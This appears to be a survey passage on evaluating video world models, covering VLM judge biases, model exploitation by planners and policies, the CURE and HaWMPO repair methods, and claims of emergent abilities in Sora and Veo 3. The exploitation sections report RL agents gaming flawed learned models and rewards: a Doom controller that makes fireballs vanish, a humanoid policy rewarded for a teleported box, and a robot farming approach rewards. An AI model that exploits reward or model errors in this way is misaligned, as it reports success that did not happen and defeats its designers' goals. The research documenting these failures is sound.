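The average in the last column shows the bias better than the F1 score that the paper recommends. That F1 score is calculated for the plausible class, so a judge that accepted every video would score about 67%, close to MiniCPM-V's 68%.

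Wang and colleagues suspect that VLMs tend to treat videos as real because they train mostly on real footage. In a separate test, they told InternVL2.5 26B that every video was generated. The share of implausible videos it detected rose from 65% to 90%, but the share of plausible videos it accepted fell from 78% to 52%, so the average of the two stayed at about 71%. The hint made the model more likely to call any video implausible but no better at telling the two kinds apart, although its explanations improved. The smaller InternVL2.5 8B gained more from a milder hint that the video might be generated, which raised its average from 65% to 72%.

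When Khose and colleagues asked VLMs to judge whether a robot had completed its task, Qwen3-VL reported success too often and Qwen2.5-VL reported failure too often. Combining several judges didn't cancel out these biases. The best single judge, Kimi-K2.5, matched human judgments on 74.4% of clips.

Judges do worse when they can detect an error only by comparing two movements. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four VLMs correct videos and simulated ones that broke a physical law, and asked them to pass or fail each one. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66% of the time, and the other three 50% to 55%. Flash scored 90% on springs, where a single frame can show that the lighter weight has stretched its spring further. It scored 47% on rolling cylinders, where the judge has to compare arrival times.

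Missing frames may explain some of these errors. The VLM judge in WorldReasonBench that compared videos directly received eight frames from each, or about one every 1.5 seconds for a 12-second clip. An object takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so the whole fall can happen between two frames. Wu and colleagues think the small number of frames also helped Sora 2's longer clips, because the frames showed the judge more events. The judge ranked Sora 2 first, while people preferred Seedance 2.0. However, adding frames doesn't reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B received four frames per second instead of about ten per clip, its agreement with people fell slightly, from 73.1% to 72.3%.

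Judges are also much less reliable when the videos are similar in quality. The judge's accuracy was 89.1% when people's ratings of the two videos differed by more than 1.5 points on the five-point scale, but 47.5% when they differed by half a point or less. This makes a VLM judge useful for finding large differences between generators, but a poor way to choose between two good ones.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's judgement. PhyDetEx is Qwen2.5-VL 7B fine-tuned on 2,588 pairs of videos, each made up of a real clip and a generated clip of a similar scene in which something impossible happens. Fine-tuning made it detect more implausible videos and accept slightly more plausible ones, so it wasn't just rejecting more videos of both kinds. It still missed about a quarter of the implausible videos. WorldModelBench's judge, a small model fine-tuned on human scores, predicted those scores better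 than GPT-4o did, but a judge trained this way can also learn the raters' mistakes.

PhyDetEx classified 86% of Sora 2's videos as plausible, compared with 72% for Veo 3.1 and 52% for CogVideoX1.5. If its error rates are the same here as on the test set, the true share would be about 95% for Sora 2 and 43% for CogVideoX1.5. Each generator was tested on only 50 prompts, and Sora 2's lead over Veo 3.1 is seven videos. The smallest Wan model tied with a much larger one at 66%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the simpler actions in its videos. A generator can look better at physics by producing simpler motion, as with MAGI's nearly motionless robots.

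Asking VLMs more specific questions helps them judge videos without any training. In PhysicsLENS, many VLMs performed close to chance when asked whether a video was physically plausible. Milkey and colleagues then asked about particular errors, such as objects that vanish, float, pass through each other or move without contact. On clips with ordinary prompts, this raised the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-32B from 0.55 to 0.75, and eight of the ten VLMs improved. The question-based score in WorldReasonBench benefits from the same approach, since each question is about one event.

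This works less well for properties that a viewer has to infer. Qwen3-VL-32B had an AUROC of only 0.57 for judging whether a clip reflected the stated property, such as tea that pours like molasses. Adding motion measurements to the VLMs' answers raised their average on this question from 0.57 to 0.70, but scoring each clip only by its generator's average human rating gave 0.68. The combined score may therefore mostly reflect which generator made the video, and a person still has to check these properties.

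## When planners and policies act on false predictions

A planner uses a world model to predict the outcomes of many possible plans, then acts on the plan with the highest score. If that plan scored well because of an error in the model, it may fail in reality. Researchers call this *model exploitation*, and it also affects policies that learn by trial and error inside a model.

### Why the best-scoring plan is often overrated

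Suppose a planner compares 16 plans that would all work equally well. The model's score for each plan is its true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and the largest of 16 errors averages about 0.18. With 128 plans, the largest error averages about 0.26. Comparing more plans therefore tends to raise the winning plan's score without improving the outcome.

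Usually some plans really are better than others. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $s$ and $\sigma$, the average share of the winner's lead that comes from error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When the two spreads are equal, half of the lead is false.

Uneven errors make this worse. Suppose that 90 of 100 equally good plans are familiar from the training data and have typical errors of 0.1, while the other 10 are unfamiliar and have typical errors of 0.5. The planner then picks one of the unfamiliar plans about 97% of the time. This happens even if it isn't designed to favour unfamiliar actions, because larger errors produce the highest scores as well as the lowest.

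*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) found that extra search helped only where the model had enough data to rank the candidate actions. The experiment used a simulation of Language-Table, a task in which a robot pushes a block towards a target. It measured *regret*, how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available, scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. When 5% of the training clips showed something other than the robot's default action, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 lowered regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

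Policy training repeats this kind of selection over many rollouts. Each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so exploiting a model error can start by chance and become the policy's main strategy.

### Fireballs in a learned Doom

The best-known case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), in which an agent played a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

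One network, trained on recordings of 10,000 games played at random, learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then trained entirely inside this learned game, using an evolutionary algorithm that kept the versions that survived longest.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. No movement does this in the real game. The learned game was only approximate and didn't keep the number of monsters right. The controller also received the prediction network's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that steered the network into a false state. The conference version, *Recurrent World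 Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), likewise explains that such policies usually fail because they visit states far from the training data.

To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game less predictable. The second network outputs a probability distribution, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random the samples from it are. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each one in the real game.

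| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with almost perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller didn't need a trick to score well. Sampling never produced the outcomes in which a fireball forms, so the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made tricks less reliable, but too much randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the right temperature, because scores in the learned game only fall as the temperature rises.

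Agents also exploit bugs in hand-written simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes hide-and-seek agents that pushed ramps through a wall by hitting a corner at the right angle. A programmer can fix that bug in the code, but developers of a learned model have to change its training or data, because no line of code sets the behaviour it gets wrong.

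### A box that jumps into a robot's hand

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The world model has 1.4 billion parameters, follows the design of Dreamer 4 and was first trained on 16.5 hours of the robot handling objects without a fixed task. A separate output rewarded generated frames that looked like demonstrations of the task. The policy learned from scratch inside this model.

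The policy exploited errors in the generated frames in at least two ways. In one rollout, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it, as if pulled by an "invisible force". The reward depended on the generated frames, so the policy earned it for an image of a lifted box even though the robot had never grasped the handle. The cause may be the same success bias that makes a carrot rise after a missed grasp, since a hand in a lifting pose usually holds something. Amigo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

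To repair the model, they recorded the cheating policy running on the real robot, which gave them data for exactly the movements the model had predicted wrongly. They did this seven times, adding 0.19 to 1.00 hours of recordings per round and 4.4 hours in total. After each round, they went back to the model trained on the original 16.5 hours and trained it further on those hours and all the new recordings so far. People also explored the generated world through a headset to find other weak spots. In the repaired model, the box no longer teleported or followed the distant hand.

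The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated demonstrations managed 7, so the test gives no real evidence that practice in the world model worked better than imitation. A policy trained in the repaired model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded only once. It may have exploited remaining errors or learned too slowly. All of these attempts came after the repair, so they don't measure how much the repair contributed. The direct evidence for the repair comes from rollouts before and after it, in which two exploits disappeared, though others may remain.

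This kind of repair also requires carrying out the bad plan. That is acceptable when a robot hand misses an object, but not when a car's driving policy has learned that pedestrians disappear.

A policy can also exploit a flaw in the reward itself, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal, and a PPO policy learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly because each approach earned a small reward. This could have happened even if every predicted frame was correct.

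### When the model and the world disagree about two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts an earlier definition of reward hacking to model exploitation. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its average total reward in the model $T'$. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

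$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

For example, $\pi$ might grasp the box by its handle, while $\pi'$ only moves into the lifting pose. $\pi'$ then gets a higher reward than $\pi$ in the model but a lower one in the real world.

The paper's main result is that such a reversal almost always exists. The result holds for any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, meaning that around some policy there is room to change every action probability slightly in any direction. The exceptions are when the model and the environment are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order, or when one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

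The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise its value in the model and in the environment. If these directions differ at any point in the open subset, some small change raises the policy's value in one and lowers it in the other, and the policies before and after the change form an exploiting pair. If the directions are the same at every point, all the policies in the subset rank in the same order in both.

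The title is slightly stronger than the theorem. A model can have false probabilities and still rank every policy correctly, in which case it isn't exploitable. The theorem also shows only that the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. The difference between the two may be tiny, and a planner may never consider either.

The problem remains if the search is limited to policies that are almost deterministic. It also remains if the search is limited to good policies, because the result covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one. The result doesn't cover a finite list, such as 100 candidate plans, where a reversal may or may not occur. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that observes the full state. A robot with a camera meets neither condition, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

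To separate small reversals from serious ones, the paper defines a pair as *ε-exploitable* only if both differences in value exceed $\varepsilon$. Planning over a short enough horizon rules this out. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any outcome, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The *safe horizon* is

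$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

No pair of policies is ε-exploitable if $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the planner, is at most $H$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a model error of $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon $H$ is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it only to 101 steps.

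The formula is exact in the worst case, but it would be hard to use for a video model. Because $\delta$ is a maximum, a completely false prediction in one situation raises it to 1, even if every other prediction is perfect. The safe horizon then falls to 2 steps. Also, nobody can measure this maximum for a model that generates video of a real room.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how much a planner can lose. If the model predicts nearly equal value for two policies, the pair isn't ε-exploitable, but the planner may still pick the one that is far worse in reality.

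### CURE and a bound on regret

Kim and colleagues instead set a limit on regret. They use the model's average error on recorded data and account for how far the planner departs from those recordings. Their method, CURE, covers planners that look at a scene $x$ and choose one action $a$ for the whole rollout. The model predicts a utility $\hat u(x,a)$, such as how close the block will end up to its target. For a planner $\pi$,

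$$\text{Regret} \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_\pi \rVert + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u(x,a^*) - \hat u_\pi(x)\big]$$

where $a^*$ is the truly best action, $\pi^*$ always chooses it, and $\hat u_\pi$ is the average predicted utility of the planner's choices. Here $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the model's error in utility on the recordings, and $\alpha_\pi$ is the density ratio of the planner's actions to the recorded ones. The bars denote the root mean square over the recordings.

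The second term on the right is the part of the regret that the model predicts, and it is never positive for a planner that always takes the top-scoring action. The first term covers the part that comes from the model's errors. Those errors matter where the planner and the best policy act, but a developer can measure them only on the recordings, so the density ratios convert error on the recordings into error where the planner and the best policy act. An error that is the same for every action in a scene doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so CURE subtracts it before calculating $\varepsilon$.

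Nobody knows the best action in advance, so CURE compares the planner with each fixed action $b$ instead. The *certificate* for $b$ is the planner's predicted gain over always taking $b$, minus an allowance for error:

$$\text{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert$$

The hats mark estimates from data. A model passes if every certificate is above $-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the loss the user will tolerate.

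Suppose the predicted gain is 0.15, the model error 0.05 and the tolerance 0.10. If the weight difference is 2, the certificate is $0.15 - 0.05 \times 2 = +0.05$ and the comparison passes. If it is 6, the certificate is $0.15 - 0.05 \times 6 = -0.15$ and the comparison fails. For a planner that always takes one action, the difference would be 2 if that action and $b$ each made up half of the recordings, and 6 if one made up half and the other only about 3%. The predicted gain and average error are the same in both cases, and only the amount of evidence for the rarer action differs.

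### Reweighting, more rollouts or new data

CURE also uses the certificate to decide how to improve a model. It trains three versions on the same recordings. The first uses the recordings unchanged, the second gives rare actions more weight, and the third shifts the weight further towards the actions that the planner chooses. If any version passes, CURE keeps the one that passes by the largest margin.

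If none passes, CURE collects more clips of any actions that have too few. Suppose there are 10,000 clips and 10 possible actions, and the user caps the density ratio at 20. If all actions are to be used equally, each needs at least 0.5% of the clips, or 50. An action with 10 clips is 40 short, and CURE collects new clips in proportion to these shortfalls.

Even when a model passes, two actions in a scene may have scores too close to separate. If both actions have enough data, CURE generates more rollouts of each to average out the randomness of sampling. If either has too little data, CURE collects new clips instead, because more rollouts can't average out a false prediction that appears with every seed.

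Kim and colleagues tried each repair by itself and compared the regret, averaged over a kicking task, a simulated robot arm and two versions of Language-Table:

| Clips with non-default actions | No repair | Reweighting | More rollouts | New data | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.436 | 0.385 |
| 5% | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.178 |
| 25% | 0.126 | 0.173 | 0.115 | 0.126 | 0.107 |

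New data made by far the biggest difference where the recordings had almost no alternatives to the default action. When alternatives made up 5% or more of the recorded actions, CURE didn't trigger the collection of new data, so the new-data column matches the one without repair. At 25%, reweighting alone raised regret, because large weights on a few clips can add more error through noise than they remove by reducing bias.

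The choice of new data also mattered. On simulated Language-Table with 0.5% alternatives, adding 300 clips chosen by CURE lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 clips of the action that the model ranked highest lowered it to 0.34. This method resembles the humanoid repair, although Amigo and colleagues repeated theirs seven times. Clips chosen where the model was most uncertain lowered regret to 0.38, the same as clips of the usual behaviour, which fits the finding that uncertainty signals can fail where data are missing.

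### Good video and good decisions

On simulated Language-Table, 22% of decisions passed the certificate. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Kim and colleagues then used PSNR to select the same share of decisions, choosing those with the most accurate-looking videos. These had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others, so trusting the more accurate-looking videos would have led to worse choices.

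Part of the certificate's success comes from separating well-covered datasets from poorly covered ones. It passed 37% of decisions where alternatives were common and only 4% where they were rarest. Among the decisions of a single trained model, its rank correlation with regret was −0.40, compared with −0.67 overall, but PSNR's correlation with regret was close to zero. With CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video generator, the certificate's correlation within each dataset was about the same, at −0.38.

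An example with the simulated arm helps explain the certificate's advantage. One model generated a sharp video of the arm's tip reaching the target, but the chosen action missed the target when executed. Another generated a blurred arm, but its final positions were accurate enough for the planner to pick the best action. Only the tip's position affects the decision, and the tip takes up few pixels. A planner also needs the actions to be ranked correctly, so an error shared by all of them does no harm, however bad it looks. Neither visual quality nor a physics benchmark score measures whether this ranking is correct.

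Chen and colleagues found something similar when they tested for hallucination directly. People labelled 50 generated chunks of robot video and found hallucinations in 18 of them. An image-quality score detected these with an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing, because the sharper chunks were more likely to contain hallucinations. With so few chunks, the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.48.

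### What the certificate assumes

CURE's guarantee holds only under conditions that robot data often violate. One condition is that the recordings include anything that influenced both an action and its result. If an operator gripped harder whenever a cup felt slippery, and the slipperiness was not recorded, the data would link a firm grip with dropped cups, and a planner could learn to grip too gently. This mistake would not show up in the certificate, because the error estimate comes from the same kind of recordings.

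Comparing a planner with fixed actions is also a weak test. If the wind blows from the left half the time and from the right the other half, a planner can beat every fixed kick and still be far from choosing the best kick for each wind. CURE's single-scene version addresses this, but it checks only actions with enough recordings, so it can't rule out a better action that rarely appears in the data.

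Finally, choosing one action per rollout excludes most of the planning and policy training described so far. A humanoid that corrects its movement ten times a second makes a long chain of choices, and each one changes the situations that follow. The tests on real robot video were also limited because Kim and colleagues couldn't carry out the actions the robot hadn't taken and had to estimate the outcomes with a separate model.

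### Lower rewards for hallucinated success

HaWMPO, the method by Chen and colleagues, handles long chains of actions by changing the reward during policy training. Their detector gives each eight-frame chunk a hallucination score $H$, and the policy receives

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.3$, an apparent success with a reward of 1 and a hallucination score of 0.5 earns 0.85.

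The policy then learns from how each rollout's reward compares with the other rewards in its group. Chen and colleagues subtract the group's average reward and divide by the spread, so a penalty that is the same for every rollout cancels out. The penalty can therefore steer a policy away from the less reliable rollouts, but it has no effect if all of them are equally false.

They tested it on three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Any world model used to train a policy stayed fixed. The figures are success rates.

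| Method | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice in the model | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| Practice without the penalty | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
| HaWMPO | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement over the starting policy came from practice in the world model, despite its errors. The penalty added 2.8 points on average but made results on the Goal tasks slightly worse. A stronger penalty, with $\alpha = 1$, raised the Goal score to 66.2%, but Chen and colleagues could find this out only by testing in the simulator. As with the temperature in Doom, choosing the best setting requires testing in a real or simulated environment outside the model.

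On a real G1 robot, a policy trained with HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts to put a tissue in a box or headphones on a stand. The starting policy succeeded in 27, and a policy trained in the world model by an earlier method, WoVR, succeeded in 29. Differences of five and three attempts could easily be due to chance. HaWMPO also does not correct the world model, so the next policy can encounter the same false prediction, and the detector has to recognise it every time.

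### Correcting the model with preferences

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) corrects the model without new recordings. An annotator sees two generated transitions and is asked which is more realistic. The wording of this question affects what the model learns. In a maze, one rollout might reach the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps around it. An annotator asked which rollout does the task better might choose the first, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

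The answers train the dynamics model directly. For two transitions to which it gives probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}$$

If the model gives 0.3 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it, it predicts a one-in-three chance that the annotator will choose stopping. Training on the answer "stopping" raises $p_0$ relative to $p_1$. RENEW mostly starts from states where an ensemble of models disagrees, to avoid collecting answers about moves that the model already predicts well.

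In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers about states chosen with RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of answers about randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while random selection made it worse. Selecting by uncertainty worked in these tests, unlike in Kim and colleagues' test, but mazes and Sokoban are far simpler than robot video.

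Preferences carry little information compared with recordings. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they needed about a million preference answers to match the accuracy they got from 1,000 recorded transitions. The answers also came from a program that knew the true transition. A person would notice a box jumping into a robot's hand, but might accept a cup that stays in a grip slightly too weak to hold it.

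The experiments measured prediction errors and uncertainty in small puzzles and simple control tasks, with no real robot, so they don't establish how much harder the repaired models are for a policy to exploit. In a maze with 400 possible moves, a model with 97.2% accuracy still gets about 11 wrong. If just one of those errors is a predicted move through a wall, a planner can choose a route that is impossible in the actual maze.

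## Emergent abilities and how to test claims of them

The Doom agent that made fireballs disappear had found a flaw in the learned game, which nobody had trained it to do. Developers also report useful abilities that appear without specific training, such as a video generator's ability to solve mazes, and call them *emergent*. The word has at least three meanings, and evidence that an ability is emergent in one sense may not show that it is emergent in another.

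### Three meanings

In the broadest sense, an ability is emergent if developers didn't make it an explicit training target. Dreamer 4's ability to follow a player's actions in the Nether would qualify, because its training data had no labelled actions from there. Checking such a claim requires knowing what the training rewarded and what the data contained.

Researchers who study language models often use a stricter definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. Testing such a claim requires a series of models that differ only in scale.

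Some people also call an ability emergent because the developers didn't foresee it. Outsiders can check that claim only if the developers wrote down their predictions before training.

Suppose a video generator gets steadily better at drawing reflections as it grows. Nobody trained it specifically on reflections, so the ability is emergent in the broadest sense. But it didn't appear suddenly, and a developer who knew that the training videos contained mirrors could have predicted it.

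### Claims about Sora, Genie 3 and Sora 2

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes "emergent capabilities when trained at scale" in Sora. Two of them are 3D consistency (a scene keeps its shape as the camera moves) and object permanence (an object still exists while hidden).

Sora had no separate training target for keeping track of objects. But ordinary footage often shows people walking behind a car and coming out on the other side, so a model has to learn something like object permanence to generate such footage well. Scale may not be the only cause of this ability. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers of Sora's successor explain how a design choice, tokens that cover both space and time, makes object permanence possible.

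The phrase "at scale" doesn't show that the abilities appeared suddenly. Abilities of this type weren't entirely unforeseen either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the GPT-1 of video with plans to scale* reports that OpenAI expected further scaling to produce more emergent capabilities, though a developer can expect new abilities without knowing which ones will appear.

Sora's object permanence was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI listed objects appearing spontaneously as a common error. A useful claim would therefore include a rate, such as how often an object comes back unchanged in 100 clips where something briefly hides it. For 3D consistency, a tester can try to build a 3D model from the frames, which works badly if the scene's shape is inconsistent across frames.

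In 2025, Google DeepMind made a similar claim about Genie 3, the action-conditioned predecessor of Genie 4. A user can turn away from a house and find it unchanged when they turn back within about a minute. DeepMind calls this consistency emergent because the model doesn't rely on an explicit 3D map. However, if the training footage includes cameras that return to the same place, remembering what was there lowers the model's training error. In that case, the memory is emergent in the sense that nobody programmed it, even though training rewarded it.

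OpenAI makes the more unusual claim that Sora 2's mistakes often look like mistakes by the person in the video. If a basketball player misses, for example, the ball bounces off the backboard, whereas an older generator might have moved it into the hoop. The model may be simulating a person who can fail, or its training data may include many videos of missed shots. One way to test the first explanation is to request increasingly difficult shots and check whether the share of misses rises as it does for real players.

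Some of Sora 2's errors don't look like human mistakes. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) shows one clip in which a dog walks through a closed glass door and another in which an object moves without anyone touching it.

### Prompting Veo 3 to solve visual tasks

The broadest published claim concerns Google's video generator Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it tasks that normally require specialised software. *Zero-shot* means that they prompted the model without training it further. Each prompt consisted of an instruction and a picture, which the model used as the first frame of an eight-second video. The study used 18,384 videos.

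For 62 of the tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues generated 12 videos each and judged the results themselves. The range of success was wide:

| Task | Successful videos |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred picture | 100% |
| Outline all edges | 92% |
| Complete a 4-by-4 Sudoku | 67% |
| Drive a robot to a blue area | 58% |
| Cover each object in its own colour | 33% |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to cheese | 17% |
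| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |
| Add colour to a black-and-white picture | 8% |

They treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that the ability is reliable. The result can depend heavily on what counts as success. In one task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person got it out with a tool in 11 of the 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them.

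Wiedemer and colleagues measured seven more tasks systematically and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. In the maze task, a red circle must slide along a white path to a green circle. A program tracks the red circle and rejects any video in which it crosses a wall or the green circle moves. With ten tries per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes and Veo 2 solved 14%.

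Results on other tasks were less clear-cut. For edge detection, Veo 3's best of ten tries scored 0.77, while the best specialised system scored 0.90. For separating objects from each other, it scored 0.74, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana at 0.73. These scores use the best frame of the best video. A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick out that frame, and Veo often keeps changing the picture after finishing the task. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore also report results for the last frame.

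The wording of the prompt mattered too. When the model had to complete a mirror-symmetrical pattern on a grid, its first-try success across ten wordings ranged from 8% to 48% for familiar shapes and from 4% to 68% for random patterns. A failure with one prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, and Wiedemer and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what it can do. But choosing the best of ten prompts after seeing the results gives a higher score than a new user should expect.

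### One try or the best of ten

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 15% of the time has an 80% chance of solving a task at least once in ten tries. If all the 5-by-5 mazes were equally hard, Veo 3's 78% success rate within ten tries would correspond to about 14% per try, and Veo 2's 14% to about 1.5% per try. If some mazes are easier than others, the average rates per try must be higher. Veo 3 is still clearly better, but someone who generates one video shouldn't expect a 78% chance of success.

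More tries also raise the chance of guessing correctly at least once. In another test, the model had to line up all the animals in a picture, and a program counted them. The number of animals ranged from one to nine, so a random guess would be right 11% of the time, and at least one of ten guesses would be right 69% of the time. Veo 3 scored higher than that, reaching up to 93% with ten tries, while Veo 2 performed at about the level of guessing.

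Scoring the best of ten tries makes sense if something can recognise the correct answer, as the program does for mazes. A robot choosing between ten predicted futures has no such check. A majority vote doesn't need an answer key. Wiedemer and colleagues tried this on visual analogies, in which the model sees how one object changes and has to change another in the same way. For rotations and reflections, both models did worse than chance, and their accuracy fell as the vote included more tries. Veo 3 usually rotated or reflected the object along the wrong axis. Scoring the best of ten could hide this kind of consistent error, because one lucky try would count as success.

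### Newer models on broader tests

Liu and colleagues built Gen-ViRe, a test of 72 prompts in six areas of reasoning. They generated five videos per prompt with each of seven models, and a VLM judge scored each video against a list of criteria. Sora 2 had the highest average, 0.560 out of 1. Veo 3.1 scored 0.486, and the oldest model, Kling v1, scored 0.198. Sora 2 did better at planning, such as choosing a tool or changing a light bulb (0.768), than at analogies (0.483). In tasks about space and time, it scored 0.537, below Seedance 1.0 Pro at 0.621, though Seedance averaged 0.301 overall. A model that leads in one kind of reasoning may therefore do worse than a weaker model in another.

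*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei et al., 2026) tests newer models on 27 kinds of task, such as untying a knot or driving a toy car through a maze. It uses realistic pictures because many earlier tests relied on line drawings, which look unlike most training footage. Redrawing four of the tasks as line art changed the models' ranking, so a test that uses only drawings may partly measure how familiar the style is to the models.

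A VLM judge gives each video 0, 0.5 or 1 for completing the task. It also checks a list of rules, and a rule broken $x$ times scores $1/(x+1)$. The final score is the completion score multiplied by the average rule score, so a nearly still video can't score well just because it breaks no rules.

| Model | Overall | Puzzles with rules | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 44.6 | 56.0 |
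| MiniMax-H3 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 40.8 |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 22.4 | 42.5 |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.6 | 10.4 | 24.4 |

A video can earn points without solving its task, so Seedance 2.0's score of 51.0 out of 100 doesn't mean it solved half the tasks. If the toy car drives correctly through part of the maze but stops before the goal, the video gets 0.5 for completion. If it breaks one of five rules once, its rule score is 0.9, and multiplying the two gives 45 points. He et al. also kept only tasks that at least one leading model solved and at least one failed in a trial. This choice affects how high the scores are, so the differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

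Models sometimes fail even when they don't have to work out the solution. When He and colleagues described the full solution in the prompt, some models improved, but only to a limited extent. The models often couldn't generate a video that followed a correct description.

Wiedemer and colleagues compared a video's successive frames to the written steps of a language model, and called this *chain-of-frames*. He and colleagues also looked for reasoning during denoising. If denoising worked like careful reasoning, later steps might correct earlier mistakes. In four open models, a wrong solution became correct in fewer than 1% of transitions between the denoising stages they compared. In the middle stages, one wrong solution replaced another in about a quarter of transitions. This is evidence against self-correction during denoising, but the comparison doesn't test whether later frames build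 on earlier ones.

### Learning a pendulum's motion without a physics loss

With commercial generators, nobody outside the company knows what the training taught. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, avoided this problem by training models on a kind of motion that they could control and measure. Each video shows a lamp hanging from a ceiling that an earthquake shakes from side to side. The lamp follows the equation

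$$\ddot\theta = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta - 2\zeta\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\,\dot\theta - \frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the lamp's angle, $u$ the position of the ceiling, $L$ the pendulum's effective length, $g$ gravity and $\zeta$ the small amount of damping. The dots denote rates of change.

They started with six pretrained image-to-video generators: Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5, Helios, Cosmos 3 Nano, Kandinsky World Model 1.0 and SANA-Video 2.0. They gave each one the ceiling's movement as an extra input, which made it resemble an action-conditioned world model. They then trained a small set of added weights on 5,206 videos. The training penalised only errors in the predicted latents, with no *physics loss* (a penalty for breaking the equation).

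The models had to reproduce three features of the motion, each harder to learn from the data than the one before:

| Feature | What the lamp does | Size in training | Models that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance | Swings most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm | The main swing (100%) | 6 of 6 |
| Arc | Rises at both ends of its swing | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
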